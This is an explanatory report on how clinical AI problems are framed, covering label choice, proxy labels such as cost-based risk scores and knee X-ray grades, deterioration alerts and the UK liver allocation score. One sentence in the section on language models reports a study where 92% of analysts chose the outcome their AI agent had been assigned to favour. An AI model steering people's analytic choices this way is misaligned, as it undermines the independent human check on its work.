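# Human Judgment in Framing Problems for Clinical AI: Labels, Categories, Inputs and Their Failures

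## How a clinical need becomes a prediction task

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of a disease or of death, from the medical record. Hospitals use it for risk scores and alerts, and developers are extending it to giving treatment advice and answering medical questions. Most risk scores come from supervised learning, in which developers gather the records of past patients and attach a label to each. The label is the recorded value that the software has to reproduce, such as whether the patient died within a day. A training program adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers then check the model on records they kept out of training. For a new patient, the model gives a number that is high if the record resembles those of past patients labeled as having the outcome.

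Clinicians usually ask for help with a need, but training a model requires a label. Problem formulation is the set of decisions that turn the need into a task on which developers can train and score a model. Existing records constrain those decisions, because reporting, communication and billing shape much of what hospitals collect. Anadria, Dobbe and colleagues (2025), in *From Data-Driven to Purpose-Driven Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers often begin with the data and look for something it could predict. In their example, a model may pick up a link between more frequent family visits and higher mortality, which exists because nurses encourage the families of the sickest patients to come. The link is real and could improve a forecast, but restricting visits because of it would not save lives.

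### One request, followed through

Suppose a hospital asks for software to "find patients who are getting worse". In *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems*, van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 AI systems that hospitals had already used for this purpose. They found 13 kinds of design decision, and the systems differed on every one.

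The target is what the people using the system want to know. "Getting worse" might mean that the patient will die soon, or needs intensive care, or would benefit if a senior doctor came to the bedside now. Early warning scores began as a way to get the attention of skilled clinicians, according to *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024), so the last meaning is probably closest to their original purpose. But no record has a field for "would have benefited from a visit", so developers choose a label from the fields that exist. The 12 systems drew on 10 outcomes, and each used between one and five of them to define a single yes-or-no label. Eleven used death in hospital, nine used unplanned transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU) and four used cardiac arrest. Developers gave a reason for their choice for only half the systems.

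People easily confuse the target with the label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class in which 37 students, all with some training in machine learning, had to frame prediction tasks in teams. In the team working on organ transplants, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, while others described it as predicting who would receive one.

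A label also needs a definition of which events count. *Mission imputable* (2026), a study of COVID-19 patients, counted any ICU admission as deterioration, however short, and counted patients who stayed on an ordinary ward as stable, however ill they became. The researchers say they simplified the label for one of their two datasets to help algorithms learn from it. For conditions with several competing definitions, such as sepsis, the choice of definition can change which patients count as ill.

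Time zero is the moment the illness began, according to the chosen definition. With a transfer label, it is the moment of transfer, although the patient's decline started earlier and staff had presumably noticed it. Developers must also decide how far ahead the model should predict, and the intended use can determine this. In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (2024), nurse managers read the score at 8 am and 8 pm, so the model predicts the next 12 hours.

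Someone has to decide which patients are eligible. Nine of the 12 systems were trained only on adults on wards, and three excluded palliative or hospice admissions. For some diseases, clinicians have in effect already made the selection, because only the patients they chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis. Diagnostic researchers call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in predicting acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms.

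The inputs varied even more. The systems used from 4 to 111 variables each, with 226 distinct variables among them, and none of the developers explained how they chose their initial candidates or whether clinicians were involved. Some inputs reflect what staff already suspect. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), which describes one of the 12 systems, notes that staff tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are actively deteriorating. The developers therefore let the model use such a result for no more than 24 hours.

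The last two decisions are the alert threshold and the reference standard. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a patient, and it determines how many alarms the staff must answer. The reference standard is what evaluators treat as the correct answer, and they usually reuse the label, taken from the same kind of records. If a nurse responds to an alert, treats the patient on the ward and prevents a transfer, an evaluation based on transfers and deaths counts that alert as a false alarm.

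### What the accuracy figures measure

In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on a ward or went directly from a ward to an ICU. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, which markets eCART, one of the six scores. The counts below use an eCART alert threshold of 94.

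| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13,989 | 59,772 | 73,761 |
| Not flagged | 2,704 | 286,461 | 289,165 |
| Total | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

The model flagged 13,989 of the 16,693 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 83.8%. It flagged 73,761 patients in total, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, was about 19%. Roughly four in five alerts were false by this definition. Raising the threshold to 97 increases the PPV to 27% and reduces the number of flagged stays by 27,079, but the system then misses another 1,278 patients who deteriorated.

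Developers most often quote AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. eCART reached 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, reached 0.829. The Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available AI score, reached only 0.808. A model with a high AUROC can still have a PPV of 19%, because deterioration is rare and even a small error rate among 346,233 stable patients produces many false alarms.

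The unit of counting also affects sensitivity. The table counts whole hospital stays. When Edelson and colleagues instead counted single readings and checked whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours, the same score at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 52.2%.

All these measures treat the label as the truth. In this dataset, 13,179 stays included a transfer from ward to ICU, which is a staff decision. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (2026) compared clinicians' judgment with several early warning scores, and which did better depended on the label. Clinicians beat every score at predicting ICU admission within 24 hours but lost to all but one at predicting death within 24 hours. One likely reason is that clinicians are good at predicting what other clinicians will do.

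### How formulation happens in practice

The best-known account of this work comes from outside medicine. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports six months of fieldwork at "DataVector", a pseudonym for a large American e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked there as a data scientist in 2017, and the research drew on more than 50 interviews. The paper follows a project at a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which sold leads to car dealers. The leads were the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and a manager wanted to improve their quality.

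Nobody could say directly what made a lead good. The teams first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance, so the task was to match people to dealers. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, which left too little data to learn from. Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, and the task became sorting people by whether they scored above or below 500. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the cutoff, and the models did barely better than chance there. The company halted the project. Afterwards, one analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart, and the explanation no longer mentioned the original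 aim of getting better leads.

Passi and Barocas call this a negotiated translation, in which the goal itself changes as people fit it to the data, budget and methods they have. They see an ethical question in that change, even though nobody intended harm and the staff never openly debated ethics, because the two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching gives nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats whatever preferences dealers showed in the past. The 500 cutoff shuts out everyone below it, though it might push dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas don't say which version is fairer, since that depends on which unfairness one minds more. They also warn that if training and test records share the same labelling error, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

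This is one abandoned project in car finance, so it cannot show how often such drift occurs in hospitals, but interviews suggest that it does occur there. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, seven of them in healthcare. One set out to predict complications of diabetes using a heart outcome, found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the measurements already available. This person's aim was to demonstrate a method, and they would have worried more about a model for clinical use. Another abandoned a model for celiac disease after realising that only patients who already looked sick had test results. Several participants had hard cutoffs for predictive accuracy, in one case an AUROC of 0.7, but were flexible about whether the label measured the right thing.

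*Physicians' and Machine Learning Researchers' Perspectives on Ethical Issues* (Kim et al., 2023) reports interviews with 10 researchers and 11 physicians at six US academic institutions in 2020 and 2021. The interviewers asked broad questions about ethics and none specifically about problem formulation, but 18 of the 21 participants raised concerns about that stage. They worried that developers pursue what is technically interesting, that careers reward published algorithms over useful ones, and that teams bring in clinicians and patients too late. Some asked whether a given problem needed machine learning at all. The sample was small and hand-picked and included no patients, and the concerns were more about which problems people choose than about how they define a label.

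Language models now do part of this work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write prediction code for settings where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. In the healthcare setting, without guidance, none of 180 responses from an earlier group of models accounted for this effect, and only 3 of 150 from a newer group did. The newer models almost always accounted for it when the request described in ordinary language how the decisions affected outcomes. A person still has to supply that description, and people may not be an independent check on the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

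### Mistakes, measurement errors and value judgments

Critics of a clinical model often say that its data are "biased" or its label "wrong", which can mean three different things.

A coding mistake is a value that anyone would agree is wrong, such as a body temperature of 370 degrees where a nurse meant 37.0. The eCARTv5 developers treat physiologically impossible readings as entry errors and discard them. Van der Vegt and colleagues found that in half of the 12 systems they studied, such cleaning was either not done or not reported.

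Measurement error occurs when people agree on what they want to measure, but the recorded value only approximates it. Edelson and colleagues used the time of the last recorded vital sign as the time of death. If that reading came two hours before the death, a score from 25 hours before the death would be wrongly included in the 24-hour window. Better timestamps would fix this, and until then researchers can estimate the error's effect.

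Defining deterioration involves a value judgment, a choice on which informed people may differ even with perfect records. Edelson and colleagues count every direct transfer from ward to ICU. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* (2026) counts a transfer only if death or treatment such as intubation follows within 12 hours, and drops other transfers from the data. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes urgent treatment on the ward and an unexpected move to palliative care. None of these teams has made an error. A narrow definition suits a hospital that wants to reserve its emergency team for the sickest patients, while a broad one suits a hospital that wants to treat frail patients early. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* (2025) states that which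 events belong together in one label depends on the decision the model supports and on the value of each possible result to the patient.

Some poor labels are only technical errors. Better data would correct mistakes and much measurement error, and it would be unhelpful to treat every bad timestamp as a moral failing. But nobody can call a label poor without first saying what it should have measured, and people disagree about that. Technical standards raise the same difficulty. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that the qualities developers look for in a model are usually vague, so someone has to specify each one and then choose among them. Sensitivity is one example, since eCART catches 84% or 52% of deteriorating patients depending on what one counts.

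Palliative care is probably the clearest case. Three of the 12 deployed systems left palliative or hospice admissions out of their training data, whereas Edelson and colleagues did not exclude palliative patients from their comparison. Better records would not answer whether an alarm should sound for a dying patient who has chosen comfort over intensive care.

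## Proxy labels: medical cost for health need, X-ray grade for pain

A proxy is a label used in place of a target that nobody measured directly. Most labels in clinical prediction are proxies to some degree. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, and loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness. A proxy can track its target well on average but consistently overstate or understate it for one group of patients, and a model that learns the proxy accurately will reproduce that error.

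### A score that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case is a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores like this to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

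Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to the score's inputs and outputs, the label behind it and the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. Their paper did not name the product, but in press coverage, Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identified the vendor, and Government Technology gave the product's name as Impact Pro.

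The data covered insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw further information from the record and considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer explained in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that patients with lower scores were never considered.

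The researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure because it depends on who gets diagnosed, but laboratory results and vital signs also indicated that Black patients were sicker. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

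The same comparison on cost showed little difference between the groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score later have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This score was very nearly calibrated on cost, as one would expect, because the developers had trained it to predict total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. They had also left race out of the inputs.

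Spending did not match illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. With the specific illnesses held constant, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that they received care late.

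Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the spending gap. Poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of transport, work and child care. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions or patients' trust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The study cannot show how much each cause contributes to the gap, but the score would have the same fault whichever mattered more.

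Cost is an appealing label largely because it is well measured and easy to obtain. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called cost "a very efficient way to summarize" a person's needs and noted that it requires no cleaning. An earlier version of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions*, described the choice of cost as a "problem formulation error", which differs from the kind of coding mistake described earlier.

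### The same cut-off for two groups

Comparing average costs alone would not have revealed the problem. Care for Black patients in the sample cost more than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because Black patients had more active conditions, an average of 1.9 against 1.2. Dividing average cost by average number of conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, a ratio of about 0.7.

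Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally ill. In each group, 100 people have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to ten. Care costs 1,000 per condition in the first group and 700 in the second. A model predicts everyone's cost perfectly, and the hospital admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least 7,000.

People in the first group qualify with 7 conditions and people in the second with 10. The program therefore takes 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second, although the second group has half the illness. Someone in the second group with nine conditions costs 6,300 and is excluded, while someone in the first group with seven is admitted. Checking the predictions against actual costs would show no error, since a person with a predicted cost of 7,000 does cost 7,000, so a more sophisticated algorithm could not improve them. If the hospital ranked people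 by number of conditions and kept the same 500 places, it would admit everyone with nine or ten conditions and half of those with eight, and the second group would get about half the places.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar exercise on the real patients. They compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

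The second figure, 46.5%, is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was. A repaired algorithm would not reach it, although people often quote it as if one would. The swaps used the number of conditions each patient turned out to have, which no hospital knows when it assigns places.

### Changing only the label

To find out what a real model could do, the researchers trained three. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained all three the same way on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

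| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The best and worst models differed by at most 4.4 percentage points on any of the three outcomes, while the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A developer who compared these models on accuracy alone would have had little reason to prefer one, and might well have picked total cost because the data were readily available.

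Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", according to Morse, because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. Hospitals do use such scores alongside other information, and the study offers a partial test of whether this helps, because doctors at this hospital made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors' extra information therefore did little to offset the effect of the cost label, at least at this one hospital.

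The researchers finished their analysis before contacting the developer. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that they were still working with the company, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version.

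Encouragingly, the repair needed no special fairness technique. It did require someone with records of both illness and spending to compare the two by race. The developer had the data to do this before any outsider asked. This comparison is the simplest of the label-auditing procedures described later in this report.

### When more information makes the ranking worse

A developer who doubts a label may try to compensate by giving the model more inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that extra inputs can make the model worse at the task people care about, even as it gets better at predicting the label.

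If the model's only input is the number of conditions a person has, it predicts 850 per condition for both invented groups, and ranking people by predicted cost is the same as ranking them by illness. Adding last year's bills makes it possible to identify who belongs to the cheaper group. The cost predictions become nearly perfect, but the second group again needs ten conditions to reach the same predicted cost as the first group with seven.

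The condition concerns patients who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among those patients, a new input is associated with a higher value of the label but a lower value of the target, or the reverse, the developer should leave it out. The same holds if the input is unrelated to the target. The proof assumes that the new input shifts predictions in a straight line, but a more general version does without that assumption:

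change in squared error on the target = V − 2C

V is the variance of the predictions made with the new input among patients who otherwise look alike, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the target among the same patients. The new input reduces the error only if C exceeds half of V. Since V cannot be negative, the error rises when C is zero or negative. An input that is weakly related to the target in the right direction can still increase the error. If the label differs from the target only by random noise, C equals V, so the error falls and the usual advice to use all available data is sound.

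The paper's main illustration comes from criminal justice, where courts want to predict offending but have records only of arrests. If two people have identical arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. But the heavier policing also makes another arrest more likely, so adding the neighborhood to a model raises the predicted risk for the person who is less likely to offend.

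For the health example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data Obermeyer's team had released, which are synthetic records made to resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller had 128, all describing current health. They counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every program size they tried, and also more Black patients.

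The experiment removed past spending and all the demographic inputs together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. The rule is also hard to apply, because checking it requires knowing how an input relates to the target, and a developer who had measured the target would not need a proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target in a small sample of people, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. Either way, someone has to reason about why the records look as they do.

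At least one vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, had already left past spending out of its models, as it explained in a 2020 test of its MARA risk scores for racial bias. It was concerned that some patients had received too much care because the care was poor, and that their bills would make them look sicker than they were. Obermeyer's patients had the opposite problem, but in both cases past bills reflect how the health system treated patients as well as how ill they were.

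### Whether cost is a legitimate target

The cost label has a serious defence. Hospitals often run these programs under contracts that make them bear part of the financial risk of their patients' care. Government Technology says these contracts are meant to give hospitals a reason to hold costs down. If the program exists to save money, it should look for expensive patients, and cost is the target rather than a proxy. On this view, the score worked as intended, and the racial gap in spending is a failing of American health care that a prediction tool cannot be expected to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost "reasonable", since reducing costs is at least part of the program's goal.

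Even on financial grounds, the defence of total cost as a label is weaker than it looks. A hospital saves money by enrolling patients whose costs the program would reduce, and these are not necessarily the patients with the highest costs. A patient with an expensive treatment already planned, for example, will cost a great deal whether enrolled or not. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programs mostly work by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what a hospital hopes to save. The top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost and 18.2% for the model trained on chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions would have reduced this share by half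 a percentage point, while raising the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

The defence also depends on what the hospital tells people the score is for. This score's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs. If a hospital said openly that it offers extra nursing to whoever is likely to be most expensive, nobody could accuse it of mislabelling. It would still have to justify a rule under which people who have struggled to get care must be sicker to qualify. Better measurement cannot settle whether that is acceptable. An insurer, a doctor and a patient with nine conditions would probably answer differently, so it matters who chooses the label. In June 2026, KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), a podcast episode from a health policy research organisation, raised a version of this issue with Optum's chief executive, asking how AI can serve patients first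 when one company both bears the financial risk and builds the software that decides who gets care.

Cost-trained scores were the industry norm in 2019, but it is hard to say how many health systems still use them. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools on how well they predicted cost, so a vendor that switched to predicting illness would have looked worse. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund in 2023 that follow-up work had found many other systems using the score in much the same way. For 2025 and 2026, there seems to be no public count of the vendors that have changed their labels or the hospitals that have adopted the new versions. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) brought Obermeyer back to discuss how far the industry has come.

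### Reported pain in place of an X-ray grade

A label can also come from an expert's reading. For example, radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, may make the pain worse, or the knee may have damage the grade does not capture. Which explanation is right affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy act on the knee and psychosocial support does not.

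Most developers would train a model to reproduce the radiologist's grade, since hospitals already store X-rays with radiologists' readings. According to slides the National Academies published about the study, X-rays paired with patients' accounts of pain are much harder to find. But a model trained and tested on grades could never show that the grades had missed something.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) used reported pain as the label instead. Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study whose participants had knee X-rays and filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 people to predict this score from the X-ray, and tested it on 1,295 others. As a secondary task, they trained the network to predict the radiologists'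 grade and other visible features, to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns.

They then measured how much adjusting for severity reduced the gap in pain between groups. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Among knees with the same radiologist's grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the original gap. When they adjusted for the network's prediction instead, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43%. The same pattern held for income and education, although the gaps were smaller.

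| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologist's grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The diversity of the training data mattered as well as the label. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples averaged 4.9 times as much.

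The choice of measure could also affect who is offered surgery. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for replacement if it was both severely painful and severely damaged. When they replaced the radiologist's grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees rated as severely damaged the same, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

Reported pain is also a proxy. It depends on mood, expectations and how a person reads a questionnaire, so two people with identical knees can give different answers. The study partly avoids this problem because its network sees only the X-ray. The reasoning, as given in the National Academies slides, is that if pain can be predicted from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee.

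That inference is less secure than it sounds. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models on knee X-rays from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict things that a knee cannot show. According to Dartmouth Health, the models predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They did this by shortcut learning, which means using incidental patterns in the images that correlate with the answer. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) describe one possible shortcut for predicting patient outcomes. Patients and their outcomes differ between clinics, so a model that can recognise where an X-ray was taken has information about the patient that is unrelated to the joint.

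Pierson and colleagues had tested for several such shortcuts. Their network predicted pain better than the grade did even within a single racial or income group, so it was not merely inferring pain from race or poverty. They also found no sign that it relied on body weight, image artifacts or patterns specific to one clinic. These checks make a pure shortcut unlikely but cannot rule out every one, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee the network used. The network also accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

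Reported pain has one advantage over cost and the radiologist's grade because it comes from the patient. It can enter the data even if nobody has decided to treat the patient or recognised the damage. It is probably the best of these labels for measuring how much someone is suffering. A surgeon deciding whether to operate also wants to know whether a new knee would relieve the pain. The study did not test whether using the network's score would improve patients' outcomes, so it is unknown how the additional Black patients who qualified under that score would fare after surgery.

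## Choosing the outcome, the time horizon and the treatment assumed

Medical cost and X-ray grades are proxies for other things people care about. Most patients want to avoid death itself, and hospitals record it reliably. But developers who predict death still have to decide how many years to count and what treatment to assume. Either choice can put patients in the wrong order even if every recorded date is correct.

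### How the UK ranks patients for a donated liver

Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 2018, donated livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to estimated need. About half of all donor livers come from donors who died of brain-stem death, and a national scheme now offers these livers to named patients across the country. The rest, from donors whose hearts had stopped, still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose who receives them.

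According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three goals for the new scheme. It could give priority to patients who would die soonest without a transplant (need), those who would live longest after one (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). It chose benefit, which NHS Blood and Transplant's official policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), defines as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

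To produce the Transplant Benefit Score, statisticians fitted one set of regression models to survival on the waiting list and another to survival after a transplant. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores every eligible patient for that liver and offers it to the one with the highest score. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call this "AI" only in the sense that it comes from a data-driven process too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads. A neural network trained on the same outcome would have the same problem.

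For a horizon of h years, the calculation is:

benefit = ∫₀ʰ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀ʰ S₀(t) dt

S₁(t) is the chance that the patient is alive t years from now with this liver, and S₀(t) is the chance without a transplant. Each integral gives the number of years the patient can expect to live within the horizon. The score counts only days lived during the first five years, up to day 1,826, though simplified accounts often incorrectly describe it as the difference in the chance of being alive at five years.

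### What a five-year limit does to younger patients

Suppose two patients are waiting for the same liver. Patient A is 64 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one. Patient B is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 years with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats these lifespans as certain.

| Horizon | Years gained by A | Years gained by B | Who gets the liver |
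|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | A |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | A |
| 20 years | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 | B |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 | B |

The order reverses at 14 years, so A would still be ahead if the horizon were doubled to ten. With a five-year limit, both patients get the full five years after a transplant. They differ only in how long they would survive without one, so a score meant to measure benefit ranks them by need.

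The real score behaves similarly. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect about 4.5 of the five years, and this half of the calculation hardly affects the ranking. In modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, patients aged 60 or over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 on the standard measures of liver disease. The score's models predicted almost the same survival after a transplant, a median of 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, but without a transplant they predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The median benefit scores were 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

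A patient expected to live 861 days without a transplant would gain at most 965 days, well below the older group's median, even if the operation guaranteed survival for the full five years. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients could reach it only once their disease was highly urgent. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The modelling suggests that this is only slightly overstated.

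A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that counting only five years would understate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers chose five years because their follow-up data went no further. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations argue that more data now exist and ask the service to give more weight to years of life beyond the fifth.

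The longest horizon isn't automatically the fairest. With no time limit, B's gain is almost three times A's, and patients in their sixties would rarely come first. Predictions for B would also have to reach 35 years ahead, far beyond what the records could support in 2014, when the service developed its models. The American and Eurotransplant programmes do not prioritise patients by age. Longer follow-up cannot settle which of these rules to choose, because the choice depends on whether a year of life counts the same for someone who has already lived 64 years as for someone younger.

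Measuring survival over any time horizon also leaves out patients' quality of life. One patient in the joint response waited more than three years, became too ill to work and said, "I wasn't living; I was existing." A score based on survival gives such a patient little priority if the disease kills slowly. But Narayanan and colleagues note that including quality of life can lower the priority of disabled people.

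### Cancer patients and the service's response

Attia, Rowe and colleagues criticised the score on other grounds in a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the waiting-list models predicted longer survival for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise similar patients without it. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer" therefore increased predicted survival without a transplant and reduced the apparent benefit of having one. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

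The absurd result probably arose because the statisticians built separate models for the two groups from different sets of patients. The patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

The scheme's monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers by 2020, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for its Liver Advisory Group. The service updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer correction had worked.

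Transplant clinicians, including Varuna Aluvihare, who had also worked on the study by Allen and colleagues, defended the score in The Lancet (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*). According to a reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the scheme has reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point may justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't seem to explain the anomaly, because the models already took liver function into account and the risk of cancer returning after surgery belongs in the other half of the calculation.

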